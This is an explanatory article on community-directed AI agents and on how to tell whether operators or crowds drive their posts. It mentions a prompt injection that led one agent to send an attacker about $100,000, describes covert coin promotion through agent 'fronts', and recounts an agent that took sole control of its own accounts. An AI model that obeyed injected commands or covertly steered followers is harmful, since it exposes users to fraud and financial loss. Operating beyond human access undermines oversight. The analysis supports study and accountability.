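# AI agents directed or funded by online communities: Truth Terminal, token-governed agents and shared chat bots

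## What these agents are and what is asked about them

Some AI agents take their direction or money from an online community. Strangers write to them, vote on what they should do next, send them tokens, and trade coins named after them. The best known is Truth Terminal, an X account whose posts come from a language model. Some people consider it the first AI millionaire, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview from the Collective Intelligence Project. Other agents, such as ai16z, give their token holders a say in what they do, and some bots are shared by many people in one chat.

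Observers of these agents disagree about who leads whom. When thousands of followers repeat an agent's slogan or buy a coin it praised, some observers conclude that the agent built a following and influenced it. Others think the agent only reflected what people had fed it, and still others suspect that a human chose the words and used the agent as a front. Evidence can help distinguish these explanations because they differ on what would have happened with a different crowd or a different operator.

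### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools or accounts, so that its output can trigger posts, payments or other actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a loop in which the system perceives its environment, decides what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating until it reaches a goal or uses up a budget. For an agent on social media, most of the environment consists of other people's posts, and the results of an action are replies, likes and sometimes a change in a price. Followers are therefore part of the loop, because what they do after one post becomes part of the input to the next.

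Some definitions are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, requires autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action on the outside world, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. A bot that only replies when mentioned would not qualify, but it can still sway people, so a looser definition is the right one for questions about influence.

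The operator is the person or team that runs an agent and holds its accounts, settings and keys. Some operators do far more than others. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale of autonomy that runs from a human who works the system directly, through one who approves its actions, to one who only observes. A community agent can sit anywhere on that scale or move along it from week to week. Staufer and colleagues also found that most of the products in their index do not disclose by default that they are AI. Community agents, by contrast, tend to advertise that they are AI, and readers have to find out how much a person is involved.

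The crowd is everyone who addresses, funds or votes on the agent, such as followers, token holders or members of a chat. An agent is crowd-directed if its actions depend on the crowd's messages, votes or payments, and community-funded if its money comes from the crowd's gifts, fees or token purchases. An agent can be one without the other. For example, if a charity paid for a bot that obeys a public poll, the bot would be crowd-directed but not community-funded.

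### One follower's message, step by step

Ready-made software such as Eliza (now elizaOS), a framework built for cryptocurrency developers, can do most of the connecting. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters et al., 2025), the makers' own paper, describes its parts. The operator describes the agent's personality, knowledge and style in a character file. "Providers" supply what the agent can see, such as the time, market data or its wallet balance. One built-in provider computes a boredom level from recent messages to manage engagement. "Actions" are what the agent can do, up to placing a buy order. "Evaluators" pick facts out of conversations and store them.

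Suppose an operator uses this software to run Marrow, an invented agent that posts jokes about vegetables on X. Dana, a follower, asks it whether turnips should have their own coin.

With the defaults in elizaOS's *Developer Guide*, the program checks the feed every 120 seconds, fetches up to 100 posts and sets aside those it has already handled. It gives each new post a score out of 100:

score = 3 × author + 2 × recency + 5 × relevance

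Each ingredient runs from 0 to 10. An author starts at 5 and gains points for, among other things, verification (2), more than 10,000 followers (1) and earlier contact with the agent (1). Recency starts at 10 and falls by a point every two hours. Dana is new and unverified, and her post is an hour old. If the program rates its relevance at 6, her score is 3 × 5 + 2 × 9.5 + 5 × 6 = 64. If a verified account with 20,000 followers and a history of chatting with Marrow had posted the same words at the same time, its author score would be 9 and its total 76. Anyone on the operator's list of target users automatically gets an author score of 10, which would bring the total to 79. The program handles at most ten interactions per cycle, so on a busy day these few points determine whose posts reach the model. The operator of such an agent controls how the crowd directing it is filtered.

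Dana's post gets through. The program collects the thread around it and builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for this reply. In the guide's sample code, the context opens with a standing instruction to be "concise and engaging", and the thread follows. elizaOS's *Memory Architecture Overview* shows that the context can also include recent messages (up to 32 by default) and facts the agent has kept from earlier conversations. Dana, the operator and the agent's own past can affect the reply only through this text or through what the model already learned in training.

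The model returns a draft, which the program publishes if automatic replies are switched on, as they are by default. elizaOS also has a setting that generates posts without publishing them, so an operator could ask for a dozen drafts and publish the funniest, and followers would still see only one post. Draft selection means the operator choosing which of several model outputs to make public.

Readers then like, quote and answer the post. Some of their answers enter the next cycle, and Dana's question goes into storage. The sample code deletes memories after 30 days unless they are marked long-term, so a joke marked that way in March can still influence a post in June. According to elizaOS, even unprompted posts draw on the agent's character and recent interactions. If Marrow brings up turnips unprompted, then, the idea did not necessarily come from the model. These are defaults and samples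 that an operator can change, so they are not evidence of how any particular agent ran.

### Tokens, wallets and votes

Many of these agents hold money or tradable tokens. A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Payments on a blockchain are final. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives the example of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that set out to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Payments are also public, so investigators can look up the amounts and addresses. But an address is a pseudonym, and it does not reveal whether a person or a program controls it.

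A wallet stores the secret keys that authorise payments from an address, and whoever has the keys can spend. So "the agent's wallet" may mean that the program signs payments itself, that the operator signs them when the program requests them, or that the operator spends as they please, and the ledger looks the same in each case. It can be just as unclear who controls a treasury, the pool of money or tokens held in an agent's name. Some developers give up part of this control by running the agent on protected hardware that can issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Marino and Juels mention an arrangement between elizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis that puts agents on such hardware.

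A memecoin is a token based on a joke or meme. National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins* (2025) quotes staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, describing a crypto asset whose promoter "seeks to attract an enthusiastic online community" to buy and trade it. (The Defiant reported that a later joint interpretation by the SEC and the commodities regulator has superseded the statement.) The staff wrote that people typically buy such coins for entertainment and social interaction, and that demand drives the price. The community's enthusiasm is therefore more or less what is being sold, and somebody usually has a financial reason to create it. That person may not be the agent's operator, since a trader can issue a coin about an agent without asking anyone.

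A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that decides by the votes of its token holders. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes a platform that applies this idea to agents, called Spore.fun. An agent there can produce two "child" agents once its token reaches a valuation of 500,000 (the token's price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens that could exist). Holders of the parent's token vote on the children's traits and purpose. If an agent's valuation drops below a floor, the agent "dies" and what is left in its wallet returns to its parent. Buying the token is therefore also a kind of vote, because it helps to keep the agent running.

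### How crowd and agent act on each other

The easiest way for a crowd to influence an agent is to reply to it, which changes the agent's context but may have no effect beyond the next few messages. A vote can do more, but only if the software or the operator carries out the result. A payment can buy a specific action where the rules provide for it; otherwise it covers running costs and perhaps gives the operator a motive to act. Gifts of tokens are more awkward because they give the agent, or whoever holds its keys, an unrequested stake in the token's price. Text can also outlast the conversation by entering the agent's memory or a later model's training data. Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's operator, considers training data very important. In the CIP interview, he proposes filling future data sets with hopeful material so that later models learn from it.

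Some people who write to an agent are not part of the community that directs or funds it. Marino and Juels report that an attacker injected a command into AIxbt, a popular agent with its own cryptocurrency, and the agent sent the attacker about $100,000 worth of ether.

In the other direction, an agent acts on its crowd mostly by posting. Some posts endorse a person, an idea or a coin, and others ask people to sign, vote for or buy something. An agent can also reward people, sometimes with tokens but more often with attention, such as a reply or a mention by name. The two directions differ mainly in scale, since Dana's message has to compete for one of ten places in the cycle, while Marrow's answer can go out to every follower at once.

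### Responding, cultivating, steering

**Responding** means doing what the crowd's input calls for, with no lasting drive of the agent's own. For example, Marrow posts about soup when its followers ask about it and stops when they lose interest.

**Cultivating** is acting in ways that attract, keep or reward followers, whether or not anyone planned it. Marrow thanks by name each person who shares its posts, and those people come back more often. The thanks might come from a deliberate strategy or from the word "engaging" in a default instruction. The purpose is often stated openly, as in an elizaOS tutorial that lists growing an audience among the things agents on Twitter can do.

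**Steering** means getting a crowd to do something it would not otherwise have done. Marrow urges its followers every morning for a week to sign a petition for a school vegetable garden, and 400 people who had never heard of the garden sign it. Charities do this all the time, and there is nothing sinister in it.

**Covert steering** is steering whose aim or source is hidden from the people steered. For example, Marrow praises an obscure coin as a funny thing it came across, but its operator wrote the post and holds a large amount of the coin. Both the aim and the source are hidden. If the operator openly owned the coin but passed off a personal sales pitch as Marrow's opinion, only the source would be hidden, but Marrow would still be a front.

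An agent may cultivate a huge following without changing what its followers do. Cultivating and steering are easy to confuse because a large, loyal audience helps an agent steer. Steering is also harder to prove, since it depends on what people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe directly.

### Four possible sources of an effect

When a crowd acts after an agent posts, the cause may be the model, through tendencies that came from training and would also appear under another operator. It may be the operator, acting through the character file, the settings, the choice of drafts or the keys. It may also be the crowd itself, or outsiders such as traders and attackers, who are not otherwise involved with the agent but see a use for it.

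Usually it is a mixture. In the example of Marrow and the turnips, Dana asks her question, the model produces several drafts, and the operator publishes the one that takes the coin idea seriously. A trader who has never followed Marrow sees the post, issues a turnip coin and sends 2% of the supply to Marrow's wallet. Marrow posts its thanks. Followers buy, and the price rises tenfold.

"The agent did it" and "the crowd did it" are both partly true, because the turnip coin needed the agent's post, a follower's idea and followers' money. It also needed the operator and the trader. Since all four were necessary, there is no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. It is more useful to ask how easily each could have been replaced. If the trader was scanning fifty joke accounts that day and would have made a coin from any of them, Marrow mattered little, even though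 the coin is based on its joke. If a dozen other followers were about to ask the same question as Dana, the crowd mattered but Dana hardly did.

Published accounts of Truth Terminal also disagree about who promoted the token. Marino and Juels write that the agent raised its value to over $1 million by promoting the token in its wallet. CIP writes that traders created and promoted the token in response to the agent's posts.

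## First check: is a human choosing what the agent says?

Marrow's post about the turnip coin is weak evidence about the model until someone finds out whether the operator wrote or selected it. If the operator typed the post, the model played no part. If the operator picked it from twenty drafts, the model wrote the words, but a person decided to publish them. We can learn about the model itself from the post only if the program published whatever the model produced and the instructions did not ask for such a post. This check therefore comes before any question about who led whom. Followers who lost money on the coin lost it in all three cases, but replacing the model will not help if the operator wrote the pitch.

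This question rarely has a yes-or-no answer, so it helps to ask which choices a person made, when they made them, and what trace those choices left. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes agents on one social network as having "delegated agency", meaning that automated systems carry out instructions that people wrote. An operator may have chosen an agent's opinions months ago and left it alone since.

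### Where an operator can step in

| Where | What the operator can do | What an outsider may find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the agent's opinions, tone and aims | The character file, if the operator publishes it; a change in behaviour on the day the file changes |
| Training data | Train the model on chosen texts, so that a habit needs no instruction | The data, if public; the same habit when someone else runs the model with neutral instructions |
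| Draft selection | Publish one output and discard the rest | Almost nothing in public; complete logs would show the discarded drafts |
| Retries | Reword the request until the model gives the wanted answer | Almost nothing in public; complete logs would show the earlier attempts |
| Filters | Block certain subjects, or keep some messages from reaching the model | Subjects the agent never mentions and people it never answers |
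| Payments | Make, approve or refuse transfers | A ledger entry that looks the same whoever signed it |

Instructions are the hardest of these to rule out, because every agent has some. Much of the evidence about them comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's personality, routine and memory in text files. These files can even instruct an agent to act independently. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one that grants a Moltbook agent "FULL autonomy" and tells it to take positions without waiting for human input. An agent that posts a bold opinion under that file is following its instructions, even though nobody chose the opinion.

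Dated copies of agents' instructions let researchers compare behaviour before and after a change. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 41 archived copies of the files that Moltbook serves to agents. On 8 February the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. On 14 February a new line told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but activity was falling across the whole site, and their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Gentle advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist. These instructions came from the platform, but the same method would work for any agent whose operator archives its character file. Outsiders usually cannot use it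 on OpenClaw agents, because their character files are private.

An operator can also shape an agent without choosing what it says. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' X accounts and compared them on 43 features, including topics, mood and punctuation. Agents tended to resemble their owners on 37 of these, and some resemblance remained among agents without a public biography. Luo and colleagues suspect that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, since the same agent may also handle its owner's documents and messages. The resemblance is slight (no correlation exceeds 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match), and an agent with no public biography may still have a detailed private file. But even if a crypto trader never asked their agent to talk about crypto, the fact that it often does is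 not evidence that the model would do the same for anyone else.

### The arithmetic of draft selection

Suppose one in ten of Marrow's drafts urges followers to buy the turnip coin. If Marrow posts once a day and the operator publishes every draft, about three posts a month will urge followers to buy it.

Now suppose the operator asks for eight drafts a day and publishes a sales pitch whenever there is one among them. The chance that a single draft contains no pitch is 0.9, so the chance that at least one of the eight contains a pitch is

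1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

The operator can therefore publish a pitch on 57% of days, and followers see about 17 a month instead of three. With 22 drafts a day, that rises to 90% of days. If only one draft in a hundred contains a pitch, the operator will still find at least one 8% of the time among eight drafts and 63% of the time among a hundred.

Selection can hide a tendency just as well. Suppose a different model pushes the coin in nine drafts out of ten, and the operator posts a harmless draft whenever there is one. With eight drafts a day, there will be a harmless one on 57% of days, so a pitch appears on only about 13 days a month. Followers would then see fewer pitches from this model than from the one that seldom makes them. They can't correct for this by counting published posts unless the operator also reveals the number of drafts and the method of choosing among them.

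These calculations assume that the drafts are independent. In practice, drafts written from the same context tend to be similar, so choosing among them gives the operator less control over what the agent says. Retries give the operator more control, because the operator can change the request after each disappointing answer.

A complete log of the agent's outputs would be enough to tell whether a human is choosing what it says, but the operator usually keeps the log and could edit it before showing it to anyone.

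### An account that no person could log in to

Engineers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport/Flashbots, a group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, tried to remove the operator's access entirely. They built TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Truth Terminal was one of the examples that prompted them. According to Nous Research, a person copied its output and posted it by hand. Followers had no way to check whether that person copied it faithfully, and a developer who has seen a password can't prove that they have forgotten it.

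The team ran the program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter what is running there. The program took over the account in stages:

1. It opened a browser inside the sealed area and asked the developers for the login to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
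2. It logged in to X, replaced that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so that nobody could get back in through them.
3. It obtained an access token, which lets a program read and post without using the password.
4. Immediately after the password change, it produced an attestation signed by the hardware, which contained a fingerprint of the software and the name of the X account.

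From then on it posted every 30 minutes. The wallet was easier because the program could generate the secret key inside the sealed area and keep it there.

Anyone can compare the fingerprint with the published code. If they match, and if the chip does what its maker promises, then no developer had the password and the posts came from the program. That is far more than Truth Terminal's followers could establish. (Doing the comparison takes some effort, and the announcement still has placeholders where some of the necessary links should be.)

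But the developers still wrote the program and its instructions. They could also have tried fifty versions in private and launched the one whose posts they liked best. That would be draft selection before launch, and the attestation would look the same. The model also ran outside the sealed area. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and the team says it simply trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. The operators could not edit a post, but they could switch the machine off. The guarantee was also set to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that a person could recover the account.

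Without this kind of attestation, outsiders cannot tell whether an operator is interfering with an agent. Nous Research goes too far in concluding that an agent without it is "just a sophisticated puppet", because a missing attestation does not show that the operator is interfering.

### Reading the rhythm of posts on Moltbook

Most agents do not run on sealed hardware, so researchers have looked for signs of human control in public data. Moltbook gave them plenty of data and a good reason to check it, because within days of its launch, agents there seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and denouncing humanity. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of this. Li also recounts that the news site 404 Media found an exposed database that let humans post as any agent.

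The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself will post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it now and then will make the intervals uneven. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give a CoV of about 0.09, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours, which have the same mean, give a CoV of about 1.2. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

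The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times needed for the calculation, so Li could not classify the great majority. Of those 9,838, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. The human-influenced group makes up just under 10% of all the agents.

Li also traced each of six viral themes to the first post that contained its keywords. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three (consciousness, Crustafarianism and crypto promotion) began with irregular ones. A fourth, agents' talk of "my human", echoed wording in Moltbook's instructions.

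A security breach then made it possible to test the method. By Li's count, the breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the site reset every agent's credentials before reopening. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the method works, since accounts with a person actively running them would be the first to return. Anti-human posts also fell from 0.43% of the total before the breach to 0.06% afterwards, perhaps because they had depended on people's involvement, or because the topic had become less popular.

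### Why the percentages are shaky

Li may well be right about particular posts, but uneven posting can have many causes besides a human. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of Moltbook agents, lists several: the agent replies at once when someone mentions it, the site limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or it wakes on time and does not post. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the busiest agents, counting comments as well as posts, and found 99 irregular. These accounts were plainly automated. One had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

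According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, cutting the interval between visits from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed the instructions exactly and posted on every visit, for five days under the old rule and five under the new one, would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 gaps of half an hour. Those gaps have a mean of 0.89 hours and a standard deviation of 1.10 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.24. The method would class this agent as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

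The outage could have had the same effect, since Li reports removing only gaps shorter than one second. For example, an agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 has a mean gap of 8 hours, a standard deviation of 12 and a CoV of 1.5. Accounts that reappeared soon after the restart probably had such a gap in their records, while accounts that joined later did not, so the 87.7% may partly reflect the outage. Every agent also needed a person to reconnect it, because the site had reset everyone's credentials. A quick return therefore suggests an attentive owner, but not necessarily one who was choosing the posts.

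The description of the outage also has problems. In one passage human-run agents come back first, and in another the heartbeat-driven ones do. The start and end times given in the methods are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Li also counts 101 comments from a group of four accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Lewis quotes a post from the same day.

Some posts also seem to be missing. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) counted 371,221 posts on 9 February alone, more than Li's supposedly complete collection contains for the whole fortnight. A missing post turns two short gaps into one longer gap, which changes the CoV. Ayan also found that 62.8% of all posts over two months were commands for minting tokens or similar transactions, so a sample of "agents posting" may consist largely of scripts that were never meant to converse. Ayan concludes that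 the data cannot settle which agents are autonomous and which have a person directing or operating them.

Li concedes that there was no set of posts known to be human-prompted to test the method on. Promotional language and other possible signs of human involvement were unrelated to posting rhythm. Li interprets this as two separate kinds of influence, but it also means that posting rhythm and the other signs don't corroborate each other.

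The share of suspected humans also depends heavily on the test and on which agents are counted. Luo and colleagues tried two tests on their own sample. One looked for human habits such as quiet nights and long breaks, and it flagged 8.8% of the agents. The other used Li's CoV cut-off of 1 and flagged 20.1%. However, they could calculate a CoV for only about 39% of the agents, and about half of those were above the cut-off.

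### Automated is not the same as autonomous

Speed is better evidence than rhythm. Lewis describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each more than 700 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is faster than anyone could type them.

Even if a person did not type an agent's comment, they may still have decided what it should be about. For example, eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its regular job was building a security tool for its owner. The owner may not have planned this, but the choice of subject is weak evidence of what the model would discuss unprompted.

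Regular posting has the same limitation. An ordinary scheduling program can publish a person's own writing every four hours, which would give a CoV close to zero. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which borrows the measure for research on online markets, treats a steady rhythm only as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior", which is about all it can show.

Some of the strongest evidence of human direction on Moltbook comes from accounts that were obviously automated. Li found four that produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li believes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. Whether or not one person ran them all, somebody presumably decided to flood the site with automated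 comments.

People can also use channels meant for agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where agents advertise jobs for people, notes that a human can use an agent's access keys directly. It therefore looks for several independent signs of automation, such as bursts of posts, reused templates and callback addresses where a program can receive replies. 10a Labs found that humans could get past the test meant to admit only agents to Moltbook, and recorded a peak of about 5,000 posts there in one minute.

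Public timing data can show that a program posted an agent's messages, but it can seldom show that nobody chose their content. Showing that requires dated instructions and a trustworthy record of discarded drafts. If the operator provides neither, it remains plausible that a person picked any striking post from several drafts.

### What operators have to disclose

Disclosure rules mostly deal with the opposite worry, that a machine will pass for a person.

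Moltbook requires a human to verify each agent by email and with a public post on X, which ties the agent to an X account. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 of these owner accounts and found that 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, so readers usually learn little more than that an owner exists. X also has a label, introduced in 2022 when it was still Twitter, that marks an account as automated and names the account that manages it. The label does not show whether the manager approves each post.

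California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. As enacted, it defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the posts are "not the result of a person". An operator who picks every post could therefore argue that the account is not a bot.

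The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its main transparency duties. Developers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

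As adopted, neither law requires an operator to publish an agent's instructions or say how many drafts they discarded, though later amendments may have changed the details. Under both, human involvement in the posts can reduce what the operator has to disclose, even though a follower of Marrow would want to know about that involvement.

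## Second check: did the agent lead its followers or follow them?

We can know who chose Marrow's posts without knowing whether the posts changed what anyone did. Followers may have bought the turnip coin because Marrow praised it, or Marrow may have praised it because its followers kept talking about it. An investigator can start with timestamps, which are usually public, then use statistics, comparisons and signs that the agent was pursuing an aim. The later tests tend to be more informative, but most need the operator's logs or cooperation.

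### Who raised it first?

The simplest test is to look for the earliest mention. The idea, the coin and the request to buy may have different origins, so searching for each separately helps. In the turnip example, Dana raised the idea, a trader issued the coin, and Marrow publicized the coin. If followers were asking for something before the agent mentioned it, the agent did not originate it, though it may still have spread it. If the agent mentioned it first, followers may have got the idea from the agent or thought of it themselves.

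A first mention is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual. When Li looked for the origins of Moltbook's viral themes, the earliest match for the consciousness theme was a post about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, published on 28 January, the day the site opened. The theme eventually appeared 14,783 times, and it seems unlikely that all of these go back to that one post. The evidence is stronger for Crustafarianism, whose founding post appeared on 29 January and announced that "The Church of Molt is open". The word is so odd that agents that used it later probably got it from that post or from someone who had read it. The phrase "my human" echoed Moltbook's own instructions, so thousands of agents could have picked it up without reading each other's posts.

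Deleted posts can also change the apparent order. If Dana deletes her question, Marrow's answer becomes the earliest surviving mention, and Marrow looks like the source of the idea. If the operator deletes every recommendation that flopped, Marrow's recommendations look more successful than they were. Anyone who collects posts months later will find only those that survived, a problem Elmas calls data persistence bias in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023). Collecting posts as they appear avoids most of it. When that isn't possible, replies to missing posts at least show that a post was there.

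### Does one series help to predict the other?

Knowing who mentioned a coin first doesn't help much when an agent and its followers have been discussing it for weeks. Investigators can instead count each side's hourly posts and test whether one count helps predict the other.

The usual tool is Granger causality. As Elvira explains in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026), one series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other, beyond what everything else in the data already predicts. To test Marrow, an investigator would predict the followers' posts twice, once without Marrow's earlier posts and once with them, and compare the errors. A common measure of strength is

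F = ln(variance of the errors without Marrow ÷ variance of the errors with Marrow)

If including Marrow's posts cuts the variance from 100 to 80, F is ln(1.25), or about 0.22. If they don't help, F is zero. The investigator then repeats the test in the other direction, using followers' posts to predict Marrow's. Elvira warns that the name is misleading, because the method tests for prediction, not causation.

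Transfer entropy is a more general version of the same idea. It measures how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about another, according to *Information Transfer in Social Media* (2011). It can also detect nonlinear relationships, such as when followers ignore Marrow's first two posts in an hour but react to the third. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) uses it to compare British politicians with journalists. It calculates the transfer in both directions, scales each result, and subtracts one from the other to get an influence score.

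A Hawkes process models individual posts instead of hourly counts. It assumes that each group posts at some background rate and that every post temporarily makes further posts more likely, including posts by other groups. *The Web Centipede* (2017) uses this to estimate how web communities influence each other's sharing of news links, and treats the background rate as covering influence from the rest of the web. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) calls the method far better than a timeline of first appearances. It does use much more of the data, but a steady background rate cannot account for a sudden outside event, such as a jump in a coin's price. The model may then attribute the resulting posts to the influence of whoever posted about the event first.

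Studies of cryptocurrency disagree on whether online talk usually leads the market or follows it. Kaminski (2014), in *Nowcasting the Bitcoin Market with Twitter Signals*, found that tweets did not help to predict the Bitcoin market, but that trading volume helped to predict expressions of hope, fear and worry over the next one to three days. *Understanding NFT Price Moves through Tweets Keywords Analysis* (2022) reports that prices predicted the number of tweets for seven original collections of digital collectibles, but that the link was weak for copycat collections. In *From HODL to MOON* (2023), the number of posts about Bitcoin tended to lead its price by 11 days, while the number of posts about Solana moved on the same day as its price. The 11 days is the delay that gave the strongest correlation, and trying many delays makes it easier to find a lead by chance. An investigator therefore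 can't assume in advance that talk about a coin moves its price, or the reverse.

The answer can also vary by topic. In *Influencing the Influencers*, Kuzma, Cruickshank and Carley (2021) used Granger causality to test how much the people Donald Trump retweeted influenced what he posted. They found that each person's influence covered different topics and that its strength varied by topic. Similarly, Marrow might lead its followers when the topic is turnips but follow them when it is soup.

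### How a price feed can create a false lead

Suppose Marrow's program checks the price of the turnip coin every hour, while most followers rely on a free alert service that runs an hour behind. Both post about the coin when they see its price has risen, and neither reacts to the other's posts.

| Hour | Price rise | Marrow's posts | Followers' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
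| 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 4% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 12% | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The followers' post count in the previous hour doesn't help predict their jumps, because it is 20 before every jump and also before four quiet hours. Marrow's posts predict the jumps perfectly, since followers always make 20 posts an hour, plus 20 for each post Marrow made in the previous hour. The followers' posts don't help predict Marrow's, because followers make their usual 20 in the hour before each Marrow post. A Granger test without the price would indicate that Marrow leads.

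But the price predicts the followers' posts just as well. Followers always write 20 posts, plus 5 for each percentage point the price rose two hours earlier. These ten hours can't show which explanation is right, because Marrow posts after every rise and at no other time. It would help to have an hour when Marrow doesn't post after a rise, or posts without one. If Marrow's server is down when the coin rises by 8%, and followers still write 60 posts two hours later, they didn't need Marrow's posts. If Marrow posts twice on a day when the price is flat and followers still write only 20, that also suggests they aren't following Marrow.

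According to *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022), if one series leads a second and the second does not lead back, then under certain assumptions a hidden cause can explain the result only if it reaches the first series earlier. The investigator should therefore check whether the agent gets news sooner than its followers do. An agent with a live market feed often will.

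Adding the price to the analysis is not always right either. Suppose Marrow posts first, a few traders buy, the price rises, and followers react to the price. Marrow has caused the followers' posts indirectly, but if the analysis includes the price, Marrow's posts will appear to add nothing. The investigator needs to know whether the price moved before or after Marrow's post.

Daily totals would not show this, because everything in the table happened on the same day. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), a study of brain signals, found that real links quickly become undetectable when measurements are too far apart. Memecoin traders can react in minutes, so even hourly counts may be too coarse.

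Feedback is a further complication. Suppose that followers write 100 posts about the turnip coin without any prompting, that every ten of their posts lead Marrow to write one, and that every post by Marrow leads followers to write eight more. The first 100 posts produce another 80, which produce 64, and so on, until followers have written

100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 posts

There would have been only 100 posts without Marrow, and none without those first 100, so tests in both directions will correctly find an effect. But if the data begin just after those 100 posts, Marrow will appear to have started everything.

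### What would have happened without the agent?

To show that an agent led its followers, we need some idea of what they would have done without it. Raw success rates do not provide this. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* reports that the tokens AIxbt had promoted by then gained 19% on average. If similar tokens that it never mentioned gained 25% over the same period, its picks did worse. If those tokens lost 10%, its picks did better, but AIxbt may have been good at spotting tokens that were about to rise anyway. A price that stayed flat until the post and jumped within minutes would be better evidence of influence.

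A comparison group can help. Suppose Marrow has 10,000 followers and 400 of them sign the school garden petition. Another account that jokes about vegetables also has 10,000 followers, and 150 of them sign although the account never mentions the petition. That suggests Marrow was responsible for about 250 of its followers' signatures.

The two audiences may still differ because people choose whom to follow, and Marrow's followers may care more about gardens. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data generally can't distinguish influence from similarity without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and then both gain weight because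 of their injuries. Anyone who doesn't know about the injuries might think that one friend's weight gain caused the other's. People who are connected may also share surroundings. If many of Marrow's followers belong to a gardening chat where someone is promoting the petition, Marrow will get credit for that person's work.

It is also unclear what "without the agent" should mean. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for systems that recommend content. People's views change over time even if nobody manipulates them, so comparing them with their earlier selves is not enough. But a world without the recommender could be one with random recommendations, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. For Marrow, the alternative could be silence, a different joke account, or the same jokes without the petition. The last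 is the best comparison for judging whether the petition posts steered anyone.

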